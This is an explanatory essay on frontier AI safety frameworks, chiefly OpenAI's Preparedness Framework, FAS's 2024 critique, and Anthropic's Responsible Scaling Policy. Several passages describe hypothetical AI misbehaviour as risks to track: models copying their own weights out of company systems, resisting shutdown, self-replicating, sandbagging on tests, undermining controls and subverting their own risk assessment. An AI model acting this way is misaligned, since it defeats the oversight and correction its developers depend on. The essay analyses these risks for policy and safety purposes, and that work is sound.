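# Jack Titus on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

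## The first company safety frameworks and how OpenAI's worked (2023)

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US non-profit that works on science policy, published *Scaling AI Safely* on 5 March 2024. The report covers safety frameworks, the policies in which developers of advanced AI models name the capabilities they would regard as dangerous and promise safeguards for models that have them. It began as a reply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which had asked for comments by 2 February 2024 on its new duties under Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's October 2023 order on AI. NIST wanted help drafting guidelines on evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

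The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the report on its *Fellow, AI Policy* page among the publications of Jack Titus, a former AI policy fellow there, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) cites it under his name alone. The report uses "we" throughout and presents FAS's response to NIST, so it is safest to attribute its views to FAS. FAS examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and judged both worth having, but too vague and not cautious enough.

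### Where the frameworks came from

ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, less than a year before FAS wrote. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. A good policy would set limits, describe the current protections and set out tests that catch warning signs early. It would also commit the developer to a response, including a pause if necessary, and give outsiders some way to check that the company was keeping its commitments.

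In one of METR's examples, which concerns biological weapons, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through a laboratory protocol. The developer would have to ensure that no user could get such help, or not deploy the model, even inside the company. It would also have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If it could not, it would have to stop building further models with that capability until its security was strong enough.

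METR hoped that this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only where tests had found a danger. Pistillo notes that these policies use capability levels as a proxy for risk, so they depend on the tests, and METR conceded that nobody could yet be sure of building measures that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also accepted that a cautious developer might continue scaling if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and every other remedy had failed, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and in October 2023, after some readers worried that its post might seem to offer these policies in place of regulation, it edited the post to make clear that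 they were no substitute.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to AISafety.info. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) 1.0, which METR helped write, sorts models into AI Safety Levels and came out a few days before the METR post. British officials then asked the leading developers for their policies on "responsible capability scaling" ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI published documents in response. In its 26 October update for the summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework that was still in development.

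The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that OpenAI's eventual document was close in structure to METR's outline, despite its new vocabulary. FAS preferred OpenAI's term "preparedness framework" and used it for all such policies, because "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue. It did not think every AI company needed such a policy. As an interim cut-off, it suggested the executive order's threshold of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a handful of developers were then approaching.

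### What OpenAI set out to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared on 18 December. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, published the same day, reported that the new team behind the framework had four members, including its head, Aleksander Mądry, who expected to expand it to 15 to 20. The team's work fell between that of a safety team, which dealt with current products, and a "superalignment" team, which worked on future systems more capable than people. Mądry had named catastrophic risk as the team's concern in the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum twelve days before the launch.

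The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. This includes existential risk but is not limited to it. The beta did not specify a number for "many". The second version, from April 2025, replaced the word with thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

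Within that scope OpenAI tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity, meaning the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the field abbreviates to CBRN;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or get them to act on it, with tests for deception and social engineering included;
- model autonomy, which takes in a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself, resist shutdown and carry out AI research.

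OpenAI considered these categories the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, but admitted the list was almost certainly incomplete. So it asked the Preparedness team to keep looking for "unknown unknowns" and to argue for new categories as they emerged. As part of that work, OpenAI ran a public contest for plausible but unfamiliar ways advanced AI could do harm. It received hundreds of entries and gave $25,000 in credits for its services to each of the ten best.

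Each category has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The CBRN scale shows how the steps work.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes from the status quo |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Access widens, but only among people who already have the expertise |
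| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Defences against novel threats are weak or absent, and far more people could do harm |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or enable anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help | Millions could die, and attacks could reach an unprecedented scale |

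The rows differ in how much skill the user still needs and in how new or lethal the weapon is. The degree of help is much harder to determine, because the definitions of Medium, High and Critical all use the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" without a measure. Two evaluators could therefore look at the same results and place a model on different levels. For cybersecurity, OpenAI did suggest a measure for one level, Medium, which a model reaches if it cuts the time a skilled attacker needs for key tasks by more than half. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative and expected to revise them.

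*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, welcomed the document and said it had exceeded expectations, but considered the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy too high. The thresholds determine when safeguards apply, so if one is set above the point at which a model becomes dangerous, its safeguards will come late even if the company applies them faithfully.

### Testing and the Scorecard

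A developer that tests only the finished model, with its refusals in place, will tend to underestimate what the model can do. Users may find better prompts, and someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore promised to test the "worst known case". For each category, the team would first test the model without safeguards, using both the base model, with prompts written to get its best performance, and versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the misuse in question. This would give the pre-mitigation level. The team would then run the same evaluations with safeguards on, again looking for the worst case, to get the post-mitigation level.

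OpenAI was to run these tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. It would run a new round whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor would cross that threshold three times during training, so the team would test it at several points, not only at the end. A major algorithmic breakthrough would also trigger a new round.

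Both levels go into the Scorecard, a table with a row for each tracked category and one for unknown unknowns. The beta contained only a mock-up, in which an imaginary model scores Medium for persuasion and autonomy before mitigation and Low for everything afterwards. Its test results are the placeholders "X%" and "Y%".

The mock-up gives an idea of the evidence OpenAI had in mind. For CBRN, biologists with doctorates would try to write instructions for producing a dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using the model as well. If the model did not make the instructions more accurate, complete or innovative, that would support a rating of Low. For autonomy, a model with extensive supporting software would try to buy itself extra server space. The hypothetical model succeeds without safeguards and fails with them, which is part of the case for lowering its rating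 from Medium to Low.

The commitments apply as soon as any one of the four categories rises. OpenAI also wanted forecasts, because some safeguards, such as stronger security, take so long to build that a company has to start before a model is found to be High.

### The two rules

The levels lead to two limits on what OpenAI may do with a model:

- It may deploy a model only if the post-mitigation level is Medium or below.
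- It may develop a model further only if the post-mitigation level is High or below.

Both rules use the score after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a model that scored High or even Critical before safeguards, as long as it was satisfied that the safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. If the risk stayed at High, OpenAI could not release the model but could keep it and continue to improve it. More than a year later, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) restated the development rule in the same terms.

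Once a model's pre-mitigation score reaches High in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must harden its security so that nobody can get around the safeguards by stealing the model. This could mean giving fewer people access to the weights or running the model only in restricted environments. For a model with Critical capabilities, the framework also requires dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly told to.

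Both rules were somewhat flexible. OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so a model too risky for general release might still be acceptable for a chosen group of customers. The development rule allowed work that makes a model safer, and OpenAI could resume work on capabilities if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe, so the rule's effect depends on who makes that judgment.

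### From a High rating to a release

OpenAI worked through an example in which a newly trained model turns out to be High in persuasion. On that scale, a Low model writes content about as convincing as a poor-quality article, and a Medium model matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model is about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

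1. The Preparedness team raises the model's pre-mitigation level to High in its monthly report and sets out the evidence from its evaluations.
2. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of OpenAI staff from across the company, accepts the evidence. This blocks deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium. It also sets off the security requirement, and here the likely thieves include foreign disinformation groups.
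3. The Preparedness team consults its colleagues and draws up a list of safeguards. The SAG agrees to it, and the chair passes the case to OpenAI's leadership, with all the documents going to the board of directors as well.
4. The leadership accepts both the rating and the plan. The board does not overrule it, and the SAG works with the Preparedness and security teams to put the safeguards in place.
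5. The Preparedness team goes on testing both versions of the model. The underlying capability remains High, but with safeguards the risk holds at Medium for the rest of development. An outside audit confirms this, if OpenAI can find qualified auditors, and the model goes out.

In a second example, the team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and now expects a model still in training to reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. It asks the SAG for an urgent review. With the CEO's approval, OpenAI stops training until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at High or below.

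In both examples, everyone agrees. The team finds the evidence, the SAG and the leadership accept it, and the board has no reason to step in. Neither example covers a CEO who doubts the rating or a launch date that the company badly wants to keep. To see how such cases would be handled, one has to look at the formal powers.

### Who decides

The Preparedness team does the research, runs the evaluations, keeps the Scorecard and reports every month to the SAG, the leadership and the board. The SAG weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI asks it to favour the most targeted and least disruptive measures that don't compromise safety, and to treat a pause as a last resort. The leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotates yearly, though the leadership may reappoint people. The chair has the final say within the group.

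The leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the decision. OpenAI specified that leadership may decide without the SAG's participation, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster" a decision by withholding its advice.

Only the board can overrule the CEO. It automatically receives the reports and the documents behind each decision, and it may reverse a decision or order a different course. This arrangement was delicate in December 2023 because OpenAI had fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before. Axios reported that the company was trying to improve its governance afterward. The board has considerable formal power, but the directors must choose to use it, against a CEO who has already decided and on evidence that the CEO's own staff have prepared.

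Changes to the framework follow the same process. Any team that wants to change a threshold submits the new wording with the evidence for and against it, the SAG reviews the proposal, and the leadership decides, again subject to the board. The executive who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore also approve a change to that threshold.

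## The March 2024 report: nine criteria applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

FAS called the two frameworks "net-positive" and wanted more developers to adopt them. It also found them underspecified, not conservative enough and poor at dealing with structural risk, which is harm that arises from many AI systems and developers together and that nobody can trace to one company's model. FAS assessed only the beta version of OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's RSP 1.0, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It named the five other companies that had published documents for the UK summit but did not examine those documents.

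FAS adapted its nine criteria from METR's outline and the two companies' documents. It described them as aspirational and said that no existing framework met most of them. Because the criteria come partly from the companies' own documents, some are easy for both to meet, such as having a process for updates. None of the criteria covers structural risk. FAS raised that problem separately, comparing AI to climate change, where the danger comes from companies' combined emissions. The criticism applies to Anthropic's RSP, which is limited to direct damage and excludes broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part.

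The table gives FAS's findings in brief.

| Criterion | OpenAI's beta | Anthropic's RSP 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Covers the breadth of catastrophic risks | Four categories, plus unknown risks | Misuse and autonomy, but not persuasion |
| 2. States the developer's risk appetite | No | No |
| 3. Defines thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible | Too vague | Too vague |
| 4. Sets out evaluation procedures | A mock Scorecard, not a full list | Detailed for autonomy, thin for misuse |
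| 5. Commits to safeguards in advance | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Has safeguards that match the risk | Not cautious enough about Critical models | Not cautious enough about theft by states |
| 7. Has governance that makes the promises credible | Commendable | Good commitments, weakened by an emergency exception |
| 8. Provides for regular updates | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Makes most results and methods public | No promise to publish Scorecards | Promises to publish where possible |

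### Coverage and risk appetite

Both companies covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. FAS noted that OpenAI's understanding of autonomy included people using an autonomous model to do large-scale harm, while Anthropic concentrated on what the model might do by itself, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Only OpenAI had a category for persuasion.

Neither company had declared its risk appetite, the likelihood and severity of harm that it would accept. NIST asks organisations to do this in its AI Risk Management Framework, and FAS wanted developers to do it in numbers. Both companies said how large a catastrophe they had in mind, which Anthropic put at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither said what probability of such an event it would tolerate. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard has made a catastrophe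 unlikely enough.

FAS accepted that nobody yet had a scientific way to measure these probabilities, and asked developers to make a start. A year later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, made a similar complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). It found that AI companies fell short of what mature fields expect of a risk assessment. It added that an advanced AI model might actively subvert its own assessment, which the systems assessed in those fields cannot do. A credible probability is therefore harder to produce for an AI model than for a nuclear reactor.

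### Vague thresholds and the spirit of a policy

FAS objected that OpenAI's CBRN levels used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" without saying how to measure it. It also objected to similar wording in Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and defined the next level, ASL-3, partly as the point at which access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". FAS argued that reasonable people would disagree about what either phrase covers.

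Anthropic measured the increase against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. But it did not define how large an increase "substantially" meant.

FAS described both companies' thresholds as qualitative, which is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, whose threshold for autonomy is numerical. A model reaches it by passing at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counts as a pass, because Anthropic expected that further work could easily raise a 10% success rate. FAS did praise these tasks in its assessment of evaluation procedures.

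Vagueness matters because safeguards are costly. A developer that doesn't share the spirit of its own policy can interpret a vague threshold in whatever way avoids the expense and still claim to have followed the text. FAS thought that more specific thresholds would make this harder, and that transparency and public accountability would help even more.

It also conceded that numbers can make things worse, because a developer might "check the boxes", which could soon become obsolete, instead of judging whether a model has become dangerous. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives an example. If Medium is 2 on a numerical scale and High is 3, a company could adjust its safeguards until a model scores 2.9 and then release it. The model would satisfy the rule while being almost as dangerous as one that OpenAI had promised to hold back. Most developers have stayed with verbal thresholds. A later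 survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that only two developers, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

Anthropic's policy suggests a way to avoid both problems. If a model passes the autonomy test and the safeguards for the next level are not ready, Anthropic must pause training and investigate. If it concludes that the test was too sensitive, it must write a new test and update the policy before resuming training. The company still decides the outcome by judgment, but the numerical threshold determines when it must do so, and the policy update leaves a public record.

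### OpenAI's study of biological threats

OpenAI faced the threshold problem itself six weeks after it released the beta. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment that tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet alone. OpenAI hoped the experiment could serve as a tripwire that would signal the need for caution and more testing.

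OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students with GPT-4 used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

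Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Its graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. The average gains for participants with GPT-4 were small:

| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, on the time people took or on how difficult they found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though it noted that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. With 25 people in each arm of each group, the study could detect only very large effects, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

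OpenAI then treated an accuracy score of 8 as a threshold for greater concern and counted the people who reached it. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not significant.

The experiment did not produce a threshold, for two reasons. First, nobody knew how much better a person's information has to be before an attack becomes more likely. OpenAI found that detailed instructions were already easy to find online, and suggested that laboratory access and practical skill, neither of which the experiment tested, were more likely to hold attackers back. Second, standard statistical tests guard mainly against false alarms, but a tripwire that misses a real danger does more harm than one that goes off too early.

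A gain of 0.88 points among experts is close to the kind of evidence one would want to decide whether GPT-4 had reached Medium for CBRN, but OpenAI said it was uncertain whether the gain was meaningful. This supports both FAS's complaint about the wording and its admission that better drafting could not fix the problem without better science.

### Evaluation procedures and planned safeguards

Anthropic's tasks for autonomy were specific enough for another laboratory to attempt. In one, the model has to set up a convincing copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it has to write a simple program that spreads to poorly protected computers on a test network. Anthropic budgeted about $1,000 for each attempt and required people to read the transcripts to see why a model had failed. It also called the five tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change. It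 had no comparable tests for misuse, and it admitted to disagreement over which capabilities mattered and how to measure them.

OpenAI promised to test at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase and every three months. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's interval, but Anthropic also had a safety buffer. It designed its tests to trigger when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. If a model fell just short of the trigger in one test and its effective compute then grew fourfold, the next test would catch it while it still needed about 1.5 times more compute to become dangerous. OpenAI used forecasts but set no such margin. Anthropic's sixfold figure was an aim, so the protection depends on how accurate the company's estimate is.

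FAS credited both companies with setting out safeguards in advance and separating development from deployment. OpenAI described all four of its levels at once, while Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Anthropic could therefore write its later rules with better knowledge, but it would also be closer to having a more capable and more valuable model when it wrote them.

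FAS listed deleting a model's weights as one possible safeguard. Under Anthropic's procedure, if a model passed the next level during training without the right protections, the company would immediately lock down the weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

### The self-exfiltration argument

FAS considered the adequacy of safeguards perhaps the most important part of a framework and the hardest to judge, since nobody had studied whether such measures prevent catastrophes. Its main example was OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level of autonomy. The argument goes as follows:

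1. A model counts as Critical if, among other possibilities, it "can self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", which means that it can copy its own weights out of the company's systems.
2. OpenAI may continue to develop a Critical model if safeguards bring the risk back down to High.
3. A model that meets this threshold can, by definition, leave, and once it has left, OpenAI's other safeguards no longer work.
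4. OpenAI should therefore not train or possess a model that comes close to the threshold.

One can reply that the definition refers to *current* security. If OpenAI strengthens its defences until the model can no longer get out, the model stops meeting this part of the definition, and the lower score reflects a real change. OpenAI also required stronger security by the time a model reaches High and sufficient safeguards by the time it reaches Critical, so under the rule as written, the defences should be ready before the model can defeat them. It is also unclear whose security counts as "prevailing". If OpenAI meant the usual standard in the industry, a model could meet the definition even if OpenAI's own, stronger systems could still contain it.

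So step 3 is too strong. A model that can escape from one set of defences may not be able to escape from every set, so it does not follow "by definition" that all other safeguards fail.

The argument is stronger as a point about timing. A model acquires its abilities during training, between tests. If it gains the ability to escape sooner than OpenAI forecast, the stronger defences will not be ready, and OpenAI cannot retrieve an escaped copy by improving its security afterwards. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected on similar grounds that safeguards should count at this level only if they operate continuously, including during training. Training a model to refuse to copy itself would also leave the underlying ability in place.

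Testing can give only limited reassurance. OpenAI's mock Scorecard includes a test in which a model tries to break through the defences around its own weights and succeeds 0% of the time. Such a result would show only that the testers could not get the model to escape, and they might have missed a method that would work. FAS is therefore right to recommend stopping well short of the threshold, although its proof is unsound. This would provide the kind of margin that Anthropic had built into its tests.

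FAS found Anthropic too lenient about people stealing its models. The RSP required ASL-3 models to be secure enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. FAS wanted theft by any attacker, including a state, to be unlikely. Anthropic expected dangerous models to help non-state attackers first, which is a reason to guard against those attackers first. It put stronger protection from states in its tentative sketch of ASL-4, and thought this would probably take new research and several years of planning. FAS's standard might therefore have stopped Anthropic from training ASL-3 models for years. That delay may be justified if states would misuse a stolen model, but FAS did not discuss it.

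### Pauses, exceptions and the power to decide

Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models had reached. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's paper for the UK summit, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Under the RSP, Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a Responsible Scaling Officer would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management. FAS saw the pause commitment as a costly signal that the company was serious.

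Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. FAS warned that this exception could undermine the other promises, since Anthropic might at any time point to a developer it regarded as reckless.

FAS quoted the clause without some of its conditions. The exception applies where AI itself would help in the defence, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. These conditions make it harder to use ordinary competition as an excuse, so FAS's concern is weaker than it first appears. The concern is still valid because Anthropic judges whether the emergency exists, and the governments it consults have no veto under the policy.

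FAS was less critical of OpenAI. It quoted the company's summary of its three-part structure, made up of the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the leadership, and called the measures commendable. It did not discuss the leadership's power, even outside an emergency, to appoint the SAG's members and to make decisions without them.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* identified the weakness more directly: nobody below the board can stop a risky decision. It proposed requiring the team, the SAG, the leadership and the board all to agree before a potentially dangerous release. It compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. Such a rule would slow OpenAI down and give one cautious group a great deal of power. But the beta treats a decision to proceed the same way as a decision to halt, although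 a mistaken release may be much harder to undo than a mistaken halt.

The two companies also differed in how they updated their policies. Anthropic required its board to approve any update, after consulting the Trust, and to record the change in the policy before it took effect. At OpenAI, the leadership decided on updates and the board could reverse its decisions. FAS gave both companies credit for planning updates, citing the labels "Version 1.0" and "(Beta)" as evidence. That test is generous, because a company can also use updates to weaken its policy.

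### The Scorecard as a governance tool

OpenAI's Scorecard was supposed to connect test results to decisions, but the beta version could not yet do this. FAS observed that the Scorecard's hypothetical tests did not appear to be a complete list of procedures. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that all the evaluations were "just 'illustrative'" and that OpenAI had not launched a real Scorecard, even though OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day.

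The mock-up also lacks pass marks. For persuasion, it lists nine checks, from political articles to phishing emails, but doesn't specify how many a model must fail, or by how much, to move up a level. In the example, safeguards make the model less politically persuasive, and its rating falls from Medium to Low. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* noted that if the safeguard were simply a refusal to discuss politics, the model could still persuade people of other things. A director deciding whether to overrule the CEO could miss that difference because the table gives only a one-word rating.

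OpenAI did plan some checks on the Scorecard. Qualified outsiders would reproduce the results or review the methods, and the SAG would call for emergency safety drills at least once a year. But the SAG, the leadership or the board would decide when audits took place, and OpenAI promised access to its reports and decisions only to the board and its own staff, with some redactions.

FAS wanted developers to publish most results and methods for any model above the lowest risk level, except details that would help an attacker. Anthropic had promised to publish its evaluation results after deployment where possible, sometimes after a delay. OpenAI had made no such promise for its Scorecards, though FAS acknowledged that OpenAI had published the biological-threat study. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company later published findings with GPT-4o and the major models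 that followed, but the beta framework did not require this.

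## How the frameworks changed after the report (2024 to 2026)

Starting in 2024, OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, which describe how a company tested a model before release. By April 2025, it had published findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI applied the beta to o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI rated o1 Medium for biological and chemical risk and for persuasion, and released it. The beta's deployment rule allowed this, and outsiders could now see what level of capability OpenAI was willing to release.

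The beta's stricter rules had not yet been tested. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The published ratings therefore showed how the company used the lower half of its scale, but not whether it would hold back a model it wanted to sell.

### What version 2 tracks

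OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The beta had listed four categories. In version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
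- Net new: the same people could not have done it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three categories passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. The beta had included self-improvement under model autonomy.

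Version 2 no longer covers persuasion, so it would not stop the highly persuasive model in the beta's worked example. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. The company now handles persuasion through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

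The last criterion also leaves out much of what FAS called structural risk, because a harm that builds up slowly across many companies' systems qualifies only if nobody can remedy it. Version 2 therefore has a rule that excludes most of these harms, which the beta had only neglected.

OpenAI moved other risks to a new list of research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and resists shutdown. It also includes sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in tests than in use, and a model's ability to undermine the controls placed on it.

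For nuclear weapons, OpenAI's reason was that the important information is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. But the requirement that a risk be measurable means that OpenAI makes fewer commitments about dangers that are hard to measure, though they may be no less serious. One of these is FAS's main example, a model that can copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI has removed the threshold that FAS criticised and has not replaced it. It does require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, once a model reaches High in any tracked category.

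### From scores to reports

OpenAI wrote that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had no operational role in its work. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

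Some thresholds became clearer. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a rival's newer model cannot raise this baseline. One way a model can reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement is by producing a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. But the biological threshold still depends on the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which has the weakness that FAS found in the beta.

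That threshold also became narrower. The beta rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Version 2 counts helping an expert only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

Version 2 no longer has a post-mitigation score. OpenAI now considers it a "flawed approach" to run the capability tests again on a model with its safeguards switched on. Instead, its staff write two documents for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG):

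- The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what result would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The SAG can ask for further work by human experts, and it reaches its view on all the evidence.
- The Safeguards Report lists the ways in which a release could lead to severe harm. It matches each of them with safeguards, gives evidence of how well these work and estimates the risk that remains.

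This addresses a fault in the mock Scorecard, where refusing to discuss politics could lower a persuasive model's rating from Medium to Low. A Safeguards Report must also cover the other routes to harm.

The testing schedule became looser in version 2, which has no fixed interval, whereas the beta called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI tests models before release, and also tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. If a forecast is too low, the company may find a Critical capability after safeguards should already have been in place.

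### Weaker safeguards when a rival has none

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
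3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single company, provided the two models offer the same help, but it works less well for a whole industry. If several developers follow it, each can add a little risk that it considers insignificant, and all of them can move towards the standards of the least careful one. FAS had warned about this kind of structural risk.

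The SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to those decisions.

### Version 2 against the nine criteria

On FAS's criteria, version 2 is better than the beta at explaining and publishing decisions, and worse in its coverage.

| Criterion | Change from the beta | Reason |
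|---|---|---|
| 1. Breadth | Worse | No persuasion; nuclear risk and replication have no thresholds |
| 2. Risk appetite | Still not met | Defines severe harm, but not how likely it may be |
| 3. Clear thresholds | Somewhat better | Fixed baseline and one numerical test, but "meaningful" remains |
| 4. Evaluation procedures | Mixed | Pass marks set in advance, but no regular interval during training |
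| 5. Safeguards set out in advance | Mixed | Many examples for High, none for Critical |
| 6. Safeguards that match the risk | Mixed | A halt at Critical, but an allowance for careless rivals |
| 7. Governance | Little changed | The CEO still decides, and the board may still reverse the decision |
| 8. Updates | Met | A review at least once a year |
| 9. Publication | Better | A promise to publish results and reasons for major releases, with redactions |

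Coggins and colleagues take a harsher view. They apply affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for its users, to the text of version 2. They ask whether each provision allows, encourages, requests or demands an action from OpenAI's leadership, the SAG or the board's safety committee. They conclude that OpenAI requests the evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands the evaluation of none. They also conclude that version 2 encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities and allows the CEO to release more dangerous ones.

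Their count of risks is the weakest part of the argument. They compare version 2 with a list of 24 categories that includes toxic content, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI wrote the framework for a few severe dangers, so it naturally omits most of the list. The word "encourages" is also too strong, because the beta already permitted the release of Medium models and version 2 only removed the label.

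The finding that the framework requires nothing rests partly on its being just a PDF file. This is true of every voluntary policy, so it supports outside enforcement more than redrafting. The point about the CEO is more specific and harder to answer. Version 2 keeps the CEO's power to decide without the SAG and lets the CEO accept whatever risk remains after safeguards.

### Astra and the halt rule

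One rule in Version 2 seems to leave OpenAI little discretion. If a model reaches Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had specified none and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

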